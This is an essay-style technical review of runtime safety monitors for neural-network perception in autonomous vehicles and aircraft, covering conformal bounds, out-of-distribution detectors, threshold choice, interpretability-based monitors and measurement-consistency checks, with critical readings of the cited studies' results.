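Developers can run a network on labelled images, note where it fails and train a second model to predict the failures. The second model needs labels only during training. In operation it receives the same image as the network, or a description of the conditions, and estimates whether the network is likely to fail.

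Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, create the failures deliberately. Their example is a network that reads German traffic signs. They list conditions that could harm its performance, such as fog and heavy rain, then imitate the effect on the image with haze and blur. To add haze of strength s, for instance, they replace each pixel's value with (1 − s) times the old value plus s times the fog colour. Combining five strengths of each of the two effects gives 25 degraded copies of the data.

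They then measure the sign reader's accuracy on each copy and use it to label the whole copy. Above 70%, the label is normal driving. Between 40% and 70%, it is that the car should limit its speed, and below 40%, that the car should stop or hand over to a person. They train a network to predict this label from a single image and test it on held-out images.

Every image in a copy gets the same label, whether or not the network read it correctly. In a copy with 72% accuracy, the label "normal" also covers the 28% of signs that the network misread. The monitor therefore learns to recognise poor conditions and cannot be expected to pick out individual mistakes made in good ones. People also have to choose the effects, their strengths and the two thresholds. A sticker may make the network misread a sign without resembling haze or blur, and this training would not help the monitor detect that error.

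*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* trains several monitors to predict when an object detector will miss something in ordinary driving images, and tests whether they do better than a monitor that raises alarms at random. The trained monitors' inputs are the weather, road type, time of day and measures of image quality such as brightness, contrast and blur.

The random monitor caught errors on 20% of the images, left errors undetected on 19% and rejected a correct output on 24%. A decision tree and a simple statistical classifier did no better at catching errors. The paper's own monitor, which uses readable rules about driving conditions, rejected a correct output on only 1.4% of the images, but it caught errors on 1.8% and left them undetected on about 40%. When only missed cars that could lead to a collision counted as errors, the paper's monitor caught none. A neural-network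 monitor caught most of them but rejected 77% of the images unnecessarily.

The paper's abstract claims that its monitor increases safety more than the alternatives do, but these figures contradict that. The paper argues that little safety was left to gain because it had already excluded the conditions in which the detector was least reliable. That may explain part of the result for dangerous errors, which occurred on about 0.5% of images, but not the result for errors in general, which were common. More likely, weather and brightness are poor predictors of whether a detector will miss a particular car.

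The network's internal activity may give a monitor more information. For TaxiNet, Păsăreanu describes rules that a program extracts from the network's neuron values. Each rule is a condition that accompanied wrong outputs in the training data, and a monitor can check it with little computation while the network runs. Of the 11,108 images, 82% passed the check. The aircraft could return control to the pilot after a set number of failed checks. In the slides, Păsăreanu also considers the possibility that the data set is not representative, and answers that the analysis covers the average case and that the system should be safe at least in that case.

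### Confidence in the assumptions of a proof

A trained predictor treats errors alike unless its developers specify which ones matter. In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues propose starting from the safety proof instead. They would list every assumption in it, monitor each one, and combine the results into a probability that the proof still applies.

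Their example is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline by sonar while avoiding obstacles. The proof assumes that the vehicle started in a state the engineers had verified, that it moves as the model predicts, and that its estimates of the pipeline's distance and direction are accurate to within a bound. It also assumes that the obstacle detector misses no obstacles, reports none that aren't there, and measures distances to within ε, so that |D − E| ≤ ε, where D is the true distance to an obstacle and E is the estimate. This last assumption has the same form as the premise about the runway, and the vehicle cannot observe D either. Ruchkin and colleagues conclude that a monitor can give only a probability that the assumption holds.

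They then ask which assumptions matter at a given moment. When the detector reports no obstacle, the vehicle depends on the detector having missed nothing, while the accuracy of the distance estimate is irrelevant. When it does report one, the distance matters and the assumption about missed obstacles does not. (The formula printed in the paper has the assumptions about missed and false detections the wrong way round, which contradicts the explanation beside it. A combined monitor has a specification too, and people can make mistakes in writing it.)

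Combining the probabilities is difficult because the assumptions are not independent. Suppose a monitor gives each of four assumptions a 95% chance of being true. The chance that all four hold is about 81% (0.95⁴) if they are independent, 95% if they always fail together, and 80% if no two ever fail together. Ruchkin and colleagues expect assumptions about one component to be correlated, because murky water can cause missed obstacles, false detections and bad distance estimates at once. An engineer who does not know the correlations can safely claim only the lowest figure, 80%, which falls to 50% with ten assumptions.

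A broken assumption does not always lead to an accident, so the combined figure is meant as a lower limit on the chance that the vehicle is safe. The figure is reliable only if the individual probabilities are. An assumption has to be true in about 95% of the cases where its probability is given as 95%, and developers can check this only against recordings with known distances. Ruchkin and colleagues set out a plan and report no experiments.

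### A bound from recorded errors

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns recorded errors into a bound with a stated miss rate. It does not require a theory of how the network works or an assumption that the errors follow a particular distribution, such as a bell curve.

Suppose engineers have measured the network's error on 999 runway images with surveyed positions. They want a bound that the error on a new image will exceed at most 1% of the time, so they choose the 990th smallest of the 999 errors. If the new image comes from the same source as the others, its error is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 1,000 errors from smallest to largest (ignoring ties). It exceeds the bound only if it takes one of the last ten places, so the probability is 10 in 1,000, or 1%.

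*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule. With N recorded errors and a permitted miss rate α, the bound is the error at position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉ in increasing order, where the brackets mean rounding up. For N = 999 and α = 0.01, this is position 990. If the position is larger than N, there are too few recorded errors to set a finite bound. A 1% miss rate needs at least 99 recorded errors, and a rate of one in a million needs 999,999. Recorded errors alone would rarely be enough for the failure rates that aviation requires.

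If the 990th error were 1.8 metres, it would be well within the 5 metres that the runway controller can tolerate. The bound could then replace the unproved premise about perception, with a 1% chance on each image that the error exceeds the bound.

#### Exchangeability

The derivation assumes that the new error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. This follows if the errors are exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability stays the same however they are reordered. Hoxha and colleagues' 90% figure also rested on exchangeability. Independent draws from one unchanging source are exchangeable, but errors on morning images followed by an error on an afternoon image are not if the network does worse in the afternoon. If every afternoon error is larger than every morning error, each new error ranks 1,000th and the bound fails every time. The failure does not show up in the calculation,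 which uses only the recorded errors, and these have not changed.

Successive images from one taxi run also break the condition, since an error caused by a skid mark tends to persist from frame to frame. Engineers can deal with this by treating each run as one item, as long as the runs themselves are exchangeable. They record 999 runs, take the largest error from each, and use the 990th smallest of these as the bound. With 99% probability, this bound covers every image in a new run. This method also avoids adding up the risks of separate images, which for 100 images at 1% each would give a useless limit of 100%.

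#### An average over inputs

The 99% is an average over all the images the source might produce. Suppose 90% of them show clear weather and 10% show dusk. If the error exceeds the bound on 0.1% of the clear images and 9.1% of the dusk images, the overall rate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 9.1%, or 1%. The guarantee holds even though the error exceeds the bound on about one in eleven dusk images. The method cannot determine whether the error on a particular image is within the bound.

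The figure is also an average over the datasets the engineers might have collected. With 999 independent recordings, the actual miss rate will usually be between 0.5% and 1.6%, depending on which recordings they collected. Engineers who want high confidence that their own bound meets the 1% target have to choose a somewhat larger bound.

Calculating separate bounds for separate conditions can bring the guarantee closer to the case at hand. Clear weather and dusk, for example, would each have their own 99% guarantee, provided there were enough recordings of both. But the subdivision can't continue down to a single image, because no two images are exactly alike and so no image has its own set of past errors.

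### Bounds that vary with position

Geng and colleagues divide the data by the state of the system, such as the position of a car, because perception often fails more in some places than in others. For each region, they take the largest error from each recorded run in that region and use these errors to calculate a conformal bound. They divide the permitted risk among the regions. For example, a total of 5% could be split into 1% for each of five regions. They use a search program to set the region boundaries, with the aim of keeping the error bounds tight where they matter most. Conventional verification software then calculates everywhere the system could go if the errors stay within their bounds.

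They tested this on Mountain Car, a standard simulated problem in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. A network estimated the car's position from images. With seven regions, the calculated range of positions, added up over 90 time steps, totaled 4.36 units, compared with 5.51 for the best version of an earlier method whose bounds varied with time. The bounds covered 95.2% of new runs, against a target of 95%. Verification took 256 hours of computation, compared with 48 for the earlier method.

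Geng and colleagues blurred the test images to imitate a change in conditions after training, but they also blurred the recordings used to calculate the bounds in the same way. The experiment therefore shows that the method gives valid bounds for a network in unfamiliar conditions once engineers have collected labelled data in those conditions. It does not test a change that occurs after the bounds are set.

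*Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader-Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) uses similar bounds on moving robots. Each robot uses its camera to estimate the position of the robot in front, with errors that depend on distance and viewing angle. A safety filter adjusts the robot's commands to allow for the current bound, so the robot keeps a larger margin where its estimates are less accurate. In Geng and colleagues' calculations, the true position determines which bound applies, but a moving robot has to choose the bound from what it can observe. A bad enough estimate could therefore lead it to choose the wrong one.

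### Conservative models of perception

A bound on distance error does not cover every perception failure. The main danger for an emergency brake is that the detector misses the obstacle entirely, though a detector that misses it in one image in ten may still detect it in time. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) therefore models how often the detector succeeds at each distance and uses those rates to calculate the chance of a collision.

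They sort labelled images by distance to the obstacle. If the detector succeeds on 180 of 200 images in one range of distances, its observed rate is 90%, but with so few images the true average rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 94%. They use the whole interval and widen it because the rate may change between the near and far ends of the range. They estimate this change from a smooth curve fitted to all the data. A verification program then finds the best and worst collision risks consistent with the intervals.

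In the test, a simulated car used a standard object detector as it approached a stationary Toyota Prius. Cleaveland and colleagues built the model from 181,000 images, taken on 500 drives at 6 metres per second. They then tested braking from 20 metres per second, starting 50 metres away, and the car crashed in 330 of 500 attempts. The predicted range for the chance of stopping safely contained the observed result however finely they divided the distances. The range from an earlier method, which used only the observed detection rates, never contained it and would have given false confidence in the car's safety.

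The theorem behind the method places the true collision risk within the calculated range with a stated confidence. It assumes that the fitted curve captures how much the detection rate changes within each range of distances. Cleaveland and colleagues report that this assumption largely held in their tests and leave the theory for later work. The model also covers only one detector and one red car in one simulator, so a grey van in rain would need new data.

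### Correcting perception while it runs

All these methods leave the network's output unchanged and allow for its errors, but Miao and colleagues change the output before the controller acts on it. A moving car has access to the output but not the true state, so they invert their perception contract to find which true states could have produced that output. The controller then acts as if the most dangerous of these were the true state.

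For example, suppose the network estimates that the car in front is 20 metres away, and similar readings have occurred at true distances from 14 to 23 metres. The controller acts as if the distance were 14 metres. It does not need the exact error of this reading, as long as the true distance is within that range.

Miao and colleagues learned the ranges from 5,000 pairs of true states and readings, collected in three hours of simulated driving under 20 kinds of weather. They trained a Bayesian neural network, whose weights are probability distributions, so running it repeatedly on one reading gives a range of possible states. In new scenarios, the true state fell inside the range 91% of the time.

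All 45 failures that learned perception caused in the simulations occurred in poor weather. The correction prevented 33 of them, and in those scenarios it lengthened the drive by only 2.8% on average. With the same perception and correction, one steering method succeeded in all 15 of its poor-weather scenarios, another in 12 and the third in only 6. So the controller seems to affect either how often the true state falls outside the learned range or how much harm that does.

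Their safety theorem also requires that an action that is safe in a more dangerous state be safe in a less dangerous one. This is plausible for braking, since braking hard enough to stop for an obstacle 14 metres away is also enough for one 23 metres away. It is less plausible for steering. If the car might be near either edge of its lane, the two possible states are about equally dangerous but need opposite corrections, so treating one as the worst case and correcting for it could increase the danger if the car is actually near the other edge.

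### What engineers still have to know

Engineers can calculate the error a controller tolerates and estimate from labelled recordings how often the network exceeds it, without defining a correct reading in terms of pixels. They also don't have to check during operation whether each output is right. The guarantee does depend on whether the current inputs, and the network's errors on them, resemble those in the recordings.

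This question is easier in one respect, because it concerns a whole population of inputs and engineers can investigate it by sampling. An airport could survey the positions of a few hundred taxiing aircraft and compare the network's errors with the earlier errors, whereas checking every output would require surveying every aircraft continuously. Engineers need to compare the errors as well as the images, because the misplaced centreline described earlier would produce unfamiliar errors even though the images looked familiar.

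Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, quantify this comparison. They build a model of perception from labelled data in one environment, much as Cleaveland and colleagues do, and prove a lower bound on the probability that a system described by the model is safe. They then collect labelled data in a new environment and calculate how likely it is that the model still applies there. Together, these steps give a guarantee such as 90% confidence that the system is safe with probability at least 99% in the new environment.

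Suppose the model allows a certain error to occur 5% to 10% of the time. If the error occurs on 40 of 500 new images, or 8%, the probability that the true rate is within that interval is about 0.9. If it occurs on 60, or 12%, the probability falls below 0.1. Peper and colleagues calculate this probability for every region of the system's states. In tests that included Mountain Car, the resulting confidence reliably separated familiar environments from changed ones.

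They need one confidence figure for the whole system and recommend the median across regions, because a region with very few recordings would otherwise lower the result. The median can be high even when confidence is very low in almost half the regions. On a runway, these could be the regions near the edge, where the controller tolerates the least error. The lowest figure across all regions would be safer, but it may be low only because the aircraft seldom enters that region.

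The method also needs true positions from the new environment, so engineers have to apply it before the system is deployed there. If fog arrives an hour later, the system has new images but no true positions to go with them, and it can check only whether the images resemble earlier ones.

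## Monitors that check whether an input is familiar

A network usually does well on images like those it learned from and worse on others, so some monitors check whether new images resemble the training images. Researchers call the inputs that such a monitor should reject out-of-distribution, or OOD. The monitor gives each input x a score s(x) for how unusual it is. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) gives the standard rule, which is to raise an alarm whenever s(x) ≥ λ, where λ is a threshold. The main designs differ in how they calculate the score.

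### Output confidence

The last layer of a classifier produces one number for each class it knows. The softmax function converts these numbers, z₁ to z_K, into positive values that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The simplest monitor treats the largest of these values as the network's confidence and rejects an image when that value is too low. It learns nothing from the training data beyond what the network has already learned, and an engineer only has to choose the threshold.

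The values add up to 1 even when the image belongs to none of the known classes. An image can therefore get a high confidence just because one class fits it much better than the others, even if none fits well. Cheng and colleagues showed 10,000 pictures of clothing to a network trained to read handwritten digits, and it classified about 4,000 of them as a digit with a confidence of at least 0.95.

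One remedy is to divide every zᵢ by a constant T, the temperature, before applying softmax. Suppose a network knows ten classes and gives nine of them a score of 0. If the tenth scores 6, the confidence is 98%, and if it scores 12, the confidence is 99.99%, so a threshold can hardly separate the two cases. With T = 3, the confidences are 45% and 86%. Cheng and colleagues found that this temperature and a threshold of 0.6 filtered out much of the clothing while preserving performance on digits. But clothing was the only kind of unfamiliar input they tried, and they cite their own test as an example of unprincipled data collection.

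### Distance in feature space

A network converts an image into a list of neuron values, the image's features, before classifying it. A second kind of monitor measures how far these features are from those of the training images. For a single neuron, an engineer can calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of its values on the training images and reject any image whose value v has a z-score, (v − μ)/σ, below −3 or above 3.

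Checking neurons one at a time misses unusual combinations. The Mahalanobis distance takes account of how they vary together:

d²(x) = min over classes c of (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

Here h(x) is the list of features, μ_c is the average list for class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the neurons vary together. Suppose two neurons each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. An image that gives them the values 2 and −2 passes both single-neuron checks, but its distance is about 8.9. An image that gives both neurons the value 2 has a distance of about 2.1.

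The monitor learns the class averages and the covariance from the training data, but a person chooses the threshold and the layer that supplies the features. Engineers usually set the threshold by assuming that the values follow a bell curve, in which 99.7% lie within three standard deviations of the mean. Cheng and colleagues recommend Chebyshev's inequality instead because it holds for any distribution. It guarantees only that about 89% of values lie within three standard deviations, so an engineer who still wants to cover 99.7% has to extend the range to about 18, which makes the monitor much more permissive.

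### Activation patterns and boxes

Researchers in formal methods, the field that produces mathematical proofs about software, have built monitors that store what the network did on its data set. The simplest version records only whether each neuron in a layer was on or off:

bᵢ(x) = 1 if hᵢ(x) > α, and 0 otherwise

With four neurons, an image might produce the pattern 1011. The monitor stores every pattern that occurs in the data set and raises an alarm when a new image produces a different one. An engineer chooses the layer, the cut-off α (often zero) and a tolerance κ, the maximum number of neurons that may differ from a stored pattern. In a layer of 100 neurons, the monitor accepts 100 additional patterns for each stored one when κ is 1, and 5,050 when κ is 2.

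A box monitor stores a range for each neuron instead:

mᵢ = (smallest hᵢ in the data set) − δ, and Mᵢ = (largest hᵢ in the data set) + δ

A box monitor raises an alarm if any neuron's value falls outside its range. The engineer chooses the layer and the margin δ. Like the single-neuron check, a box ignores how neurons vary together. If the two correlated neurons have each reached both 2 and −2 at some point, the box accepts an input that puts one at 2 and the other at −2, even though no training image came close to that combination. The resolution boxes of Wu, Falcone and Bensalem reduce this empty space by clustering the data and drawing a box around each cluster, but the engineer must then choose the clustering too. Cheng and colleagues note that most of these methods don't specify which layer to monitor.

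### What a proof about the monitor covers

Pattern and box monitors are guaranteed to accept every image in the data set D used to build them, because the monitor stores each image's pattern or stretches its ranges to include each image's features. But a box of infinite width would have the same guarantee. The guarantee does not imply that the network is right about the other images in the box or wrong about those outside it.

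Even the images in D may not belong there. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, checked 12,212 training images of runways against their operational design domain, the range of positions and angles they had specified for a landing aircraft. They found 4,344 images outside it. A box built from the full set would provably enclose those images, so they removed them before training.

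A network can also misclassify some of the images it was trained on. Guérin and colleagues used a network that misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and these tended to be outliers that stretched the monitors' boxes. When they rebuilt the box monitors from only the correctly classified images, the monitors caught an average of 77% of the network's errors, up from 75%, with almost no increase in false alarms. The improvement is small but consistent, and it came from giving up the guarantee that the monitor accepts every training image.

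Cheng and colleagues describe a more ambitious proof that uses the box as an assumption. Engineers list unsafe outputs and prove that the network's later layers never produce one from features inside the box. During operation, the monitor checks that the features are inside it. The proof needs no statement about pixels, and the system can check the assumption exactly while it runs, which it can't do for the premise about perception error.

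However, the proof limits which outputs can occur but does not show that they are correct. In the runway example, engineers might prove that the network never reports an offset of more than 12 metres. It could still report 3.9 metres when the true offset is 9.9 metres, even with every neuron inside its range.

### Where familiar images end

Guérin and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of defining "familiar" by brightening photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes.

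| Brightness factor | Share classified correctly |
|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 93.7% |
| 2 | 80.4% |
| 3 | 55.2% |
| 4 | 37.9% |

These figures do not show where the images become unfamiliar. A monitor that rejects every image at factor 2 raises a false alarm on about four in five of them, and one that accepts every image misses the errors on the other fifth. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* justifies OOD detection by saying that a model cannot make correct predictions outside its training set. To maintain this, one would have to count most of the images at factor 2 as familiar and the rest as unfamiliar, although all have undergone the same change.

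New classes seem to give a clearer boundary, since a picture of a frog is plainly unfamiliar to a classifier trained only on cats and dogs. But Guérin and colleagues ask whether a dog at factor 4 still counts as a picture of a dog. Other researchers have had two people label images independently and kept those that both considered unfamiliar. This produces labels that both people agree on, but the images that are hard for people may differ from those that are hard for a network.

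An exact definition could use accuracy. A set of images would count as OOD if the network's accuracy on it fell below, for example, 70%, which would place the boundary between factors 2 and 3. Guérin and colleagues point out that this definition depends on the network and applies only to sets. A monitor could use it to detect a drop in performance over the past hour, but not to classify the aircraft's current image as OOD or not.

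The scores also do not reliably track danger. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compared how detectors score several kinds of input that are unfamiliar to models trained on CIFAR-10. Every detector scored flipped images and images deliberately altered to cause errors as more familiar than images of butterflies or handwritten digits.

### A perfect detector of unfamiliar images

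In 2022 Guérin and colleagues tested how much safety a monitor could add by recognising unfamiliar images perfectly. They created 54 scenarios by combining three collections of small images, two network designs and nine kinds of unfamiliar input. These inputs were three sets of new classes, three changes in image quality (brightness, blur and pixelation) and three adversarial attacks. Because they knew each image's source, they could simulate a detector that rejected every unfamiliar image and accepted every familiar one.

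They then measured the perfect detector's recall, the share of the network's errors that it rejected. In the 18 scenarios with new classes, the median recall was below 0.93, so in at least half of them the detector let through more than 7% of the errors. Recall was even lower for the changes in quality and the attacks, where the detector also rejected many correct outputs.

The figure for new classes depends heavily on how common they are. The network misclassifies every image of a new class by definition, and the perfect detector catches all of these errors, missing only those on familiar images. If half the images belong to new classes and the network is wrong on 7% of the others, recall is 1/1.07, or about 93%. If only 1% belong to new classes, recall falls to about 13%. A test with many unfamiliar images can therefore make OOD detection look far more protective than it would be for a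 system that operates mostly in familiar conditions.

The networks in that experiment are now old, but a larger comparison found a similar gap between recognising unfamiliar images and recognising errors. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of one network design, all trained on the same photographs by different methods. It measured performance by AUROC, here the probability that a detector rates a random unfamiliar image as more unusual than a random familiar one, so guessing would score 50%.

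One detector, GRAM, uses statistics from many layers of the network. It scored about 90% at separating unfamiliar images from familiar ones, whether or not the network had classified the familiar ones correctly. It scored 50% at separating the network's errors on familiar images from its correct answers, while plain output confidence scored 85%. Output confidence scored 91% at separating unfamiliar images from familiar ones the network had classified correctly, but only 68% when the network had misclassified the familiar ones. Krumpl and colleagues count GRAM's insensitivity to errors as a strength, which makes sense if the aim is to detect unfamiliarity. An engineer who wants to catch wrong outputs would also need another method.

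No detector was best for all 56 networks. The particular pairing of network and detector explained about 21% of the variation in performance, more than either did alone. This weakens one advantage of the Simplex design, that developers can retrain the complex component without repeating the safety argument. If the monitor reads the network's internal values, developers would have to re-evaluate the monitor each time they retrain the network.

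### Whether the detectors measure unfamiliarity

Li and colleagues argue that the usual detectors are unsuited even to recognising unfamiliar images. Feature distance measures whether an image produces unusual features, and output confidence measures whether the network is unsure which known class to choose. Neither measures whether the image comes from a different source.

In one demonstration, a network learned to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. Dogs produced almost the same features as cats, because the network had never needed to tell the two apart. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

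The same problem appeared in larger networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate the features of familiar images from those of unfamiliar ones, using examples of both. A real monitor would not have the unfamiliar examples, so this classifier indicates roughly the best a feature-based monitor could do. It still could not cleanly separate the harder cases. The features lacked some of the information needed to recognise these images.

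Where the information was present, the monitor could not identify which features carried it. Selecting the most useful features for a given set of unfamiliar images raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average. But the best features for one set made detection worse on others, so an engineer who does not know which unfamiliar inputs the system will encounter cannot tell which features to select.

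Output confidence was an unreliable sign of familiarity. The networks often gave low confidence to familiar photographs that contained several objects and high confidence to unfamiliar pictures of striped textures. Li and colleagues set the monitors' thresholds to accept 95% of familiar images, then tested 14 networks on three collections of unfamiliar images. On average, the monitors accepted about two-thirds of these as well.

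Some of these failures matter less than others for a safety monitor. A photograph with several objects is familiar, but the network may well get it wrong, so an alarm could be appropriate. This would fit Krumpl and colleagues' finding that confidence predicts errors fairly well on familiar images. The striped textures are more serious, because the network is confident in an answer that is certain to be wrong.

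### Remedies that fell short

Li and colleagues also tested the most common proposals for improving these detectors. Combining confidence with feature distance helped on some collections of images but not consistently, since both fail when familiar and unfamiliar images share the same features. Larger networks with more varied training did better. An ordinary network accepted 77% of photographs from outside ImageNet's classes when judged by output confidence, while the largest network tested accepted 56%. The classifier trained on both familiar and unfamiliar images still fell more than five percentage points short of perfect separation when it used the largest network's features.

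Another approach, outlier exposure, trains the network to give low-confidence predictions on a collection of unfamiliar images. This improved the detection of most new classes. But it reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects seen under changed conditions, because the network had learned to give low confidence to images it could have classified correctly. For an aircraft that has to land in haze, this loss of accuracy could outweigh the better detection.

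Developers could instead add a class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It put bottles and cans in the extra class, but it did not reliably put hamsters and mice there, which are more like porcupines.

Ensembles and Bayesian networks measure how much different plausible versions of a model disagree. Training on more data of the familiar kind makes these versions disagree less, even though unfamiliar inputs are no less common. In a test with three classes, detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse as the training set grew.

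Knowing how probable an image is under the training distribution is not enough to tell whether it is familiar, as Li and colleagues show with a one-dimensional example. This limits generative models, which seem more promising because they estimate that probability directly. Suppose familiar and unfamiliar values follow bell curves centred on 0 and 2 respectively, both with a standard deviation of 1. The values 1.5 and −1.5 are equally probable under the familiar curve, so a perfect model of that curve gives them the same score. But 1.5 is about 2.7 times as probable under the unfamiliar curve as under the familiar one, while −1.5 is only about 1/150 as probable. To tell them apart, a monitor needs some information about what unfamiliar values look like.

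People also have to decide which differences matter. If a data set contains equal numbers of dogs and cats, but 1,000 breeds of dog and only 10 of cat, a model that has learned the frequency of each breed may treat any dog as 100 times more unusual than any cat. An engineer who wants to detect animals other than dogs and cats would have to tell the model to ignore breeds, and that instruction is a small specification of what counts as familiar.

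### Model scope as the target

Guérin and colleagues propose judging monitors by model scope, the set of inputs on which the network is correct, instead of by whether they recognise unfamiliar images. The same monitors can be used. Developers run the network on labelled images, note where it is wrong, and count how many of those errors and how many correct outputs the monitor rejects. They do not have to decide whether a brightened photograph is familiar.

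The choice of test affects which monitor looks best. When Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors across their 54 scenarios, a box monitor clearly caught the largest share of the network's errors but had no clear lead at catching unfamiliar images. A developer who relied on the usual benchmark, which tests for unfamiliar images, could have passed over the most cautious monitor.

Model scope still requires someone to choose what counts as a wrong answer. For a network that estimates a quantity, this means setting an error limit. In the runway case, engineers can derive the limit from the controller. Dario and colleagues, who also combined three kinds of monitor on runway images, counted a detection as correct if the predicted and true outlines overlapped by at least 70% of their combined area. Most applications use 50%, which would give the same network a larger scope.

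The greater limitation is that model scope depends on the ground truth. Dario and colleagues call the definition "purely theoretical" because applying it everywhere would require the right answer for every possible input. Engineers can therefore use model scope to better measure a monitor on labelled images, but the monitor cannot use it as a rule during operation.

### Choosing a threshold for unknown threats

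A good score is of little use if the threshold is badly chosen. Many papers avoid this problem by reporting AUROC, which averages over all thresholds, but a working monitor has to use a single threshold. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, studied how well developers can choose that threshold without knowing what will go wrong.

The study tested 24 combinations of data set, network and monitor against nine threats, such as blur or a new class. For each threat, it set the monitor's threshold in four ways, using familiar images alone or familiar images plus the actual threat, the eight other threats, or all nine. Repeating this for two measures of a good threshold gave 1,728 results. The study judged the monitors by whether they detected the network's errors, not by whether they detected unfamiliar images.

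One of the measures was the geometric mean of recall and specificity, the share of correct outputs that the monitor accepts. This mean is zero for a monitor that rejects everything. Dang and colleagues had first tried F1, a more common measure, but in 116 of 864 trials the threshold they selected with it rejected every image. They kept F1 as the other measure only after balancing the numbers of errors and correct outputs.

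Thresholds were best when developers knew the actual threat. When they didn't, a threshold set on familiar images alone did as well as or better than one that also used other threats. Adding the actual threat to a pool of all the others made no significant difference, because its examples were too few among the rest.

Dang and colleagues show how this happens with an adversarial attack on CIFAR-10 and a Mahalanobis monitor, a case they selected because the methods differed so much. With the threshold set on familiar images and the attack itself, the monitor caught 88% of errors and accepted 71% of correct outputs. With the threshold set on familiar images and the other eight threats, it caught only 61% of errors and accepted 84% of correct outputs. Some of those threats changed the images a great deal without causing errors, which pushed the threshold too high. With the threshold set on familiar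 images alone, the monitor caught 91% of errors and accepted 68% of correct outputs, close to the best result.

Researchers commonly set the monitor's threshold to accept 95% of familiar or correctly classified images. This performed worse than an optimised threshold on measures that balance missed and false alarms. Conformal calibration can make such a percentage reliable for images like the recorded ones, but it does not control how many errors the monitor misses when conditions change. Optimising the threshold is difficult because developers add a monitor largely to guard against threats they have not foreseen. If they knew a threat well enough to tune the threshold for it, they could usually also train the network on it.

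### Reading a landing network's features

The features in these monitors have no stated meaning, so nobody can check whether a given box or distance is reasonable. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, try to make the features readable. Their network locates the four corners of a runway in images from a landing approach. They break its internal features into 512 recurring components, or atoms, and represent each part of an image with at most eight of them.

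They then sort the atoms using images from four sources (a flight simulator and three satellite or mapping services). They count an atom as content if it is active about equally often in all four, and as style if it is active mostly in some of them. The content atoms they inspected responded to runway markings, tarmac edges and horizon lines, while the style atoms responded to textures and rendering artefacts. By their measure, about 82% of the network's reliance was on content.

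The monitor calculates the probability that an image contains enough of the right structure:

p = σ(b + β₁a₁ + … + β₅₁₂a₅₁₂)

Here aⱼ is 1 if atom j is active and 0 otherwise, and σ converts any number into a probability. Training learns b and the weights βⱼ, but b cannot be positive and no weight can be negative. The monitor therefore rejects by default, and each active atom can only count in favour of accepting. One version used 34 atoms, 78% of which were content atoms, and reached an AUROC of 0.96. An inspector could look at the image patches that activate each of the 34 and judge whether they ought to matter.

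Valentin and colleagues tested their monitor on an easier task than catching the network's errors. They call their method "out-of-model-scope" detection, but they use the term for images that lack the features the network relies on, not for images on which it is wrong. The monitor had to reject crops that contained none of the four runway corners, so the result shows that it can tell whether a runway is in view. The network's average error was above 1.9 pixels on half of the test images, all of which showed a runway, and errors of more than two pixels can misplace the aircraft by hundreds of metres. Valentin and colleagues did not test whether the monitor rejects the images with large errors.

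Reliance on content did not predict accuracy either. A second network, which was not pretrained on general images, relied on content almost as much (80%), but its mean error was 7.4 pixels, compared with 4.4 for the first.

Which atoms count as content also depends on the choice of image sources. If all four sources show clear skies, an atom that responds to clear sky will count as content, and the monitor may treat good weather as evidence of a runway. Valentin and colleagues say that certification still requires, among other steps, a formal specification of which atoms should count as content.

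## Monitors that check whether measurements agree

A system that measures the same quantity in several ways can compare the results. If they differ by more than their usual noise, at least one of them is wrong. A monitor can detect this without knowing the true value or checking whether an image resembles the training data. Aircraft have long used this method with satellite navigation, and engineers are now adapting it to cameras that guide an aircraft to a runway.

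### Surplus measurements in satellite navigation

A satellite receiver works out its distance to each satellite from the travel time of a radio signal. It must solve for four unknowns, the three coordinates of its position and the error of its own clock, so it needs at least four satellites. With more than four, it can check whether the measurements are consistent. Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) uses this check to detect faults such as a jump in a satellite's clock or a forged signal.

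Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, review the standard version. It describes the measurements as

z = Hx + v + f

Here z is the list of measurements, x the unknown state, v ordinary noise and f any fault. The matrix H gives the effect of the state on each measurement. The receiver finds the estimate x̂ that best fits the measurements, then calculates the residual, r = z − Hx̂, which is the part the fit leaves unexplained. If there is no fault, the sum of the squared residuals, scaled by the expected noise, follows a chi-squared distribution. The monitor raises an alarm when the sum is so large that noise alone is unlikely to explain it.

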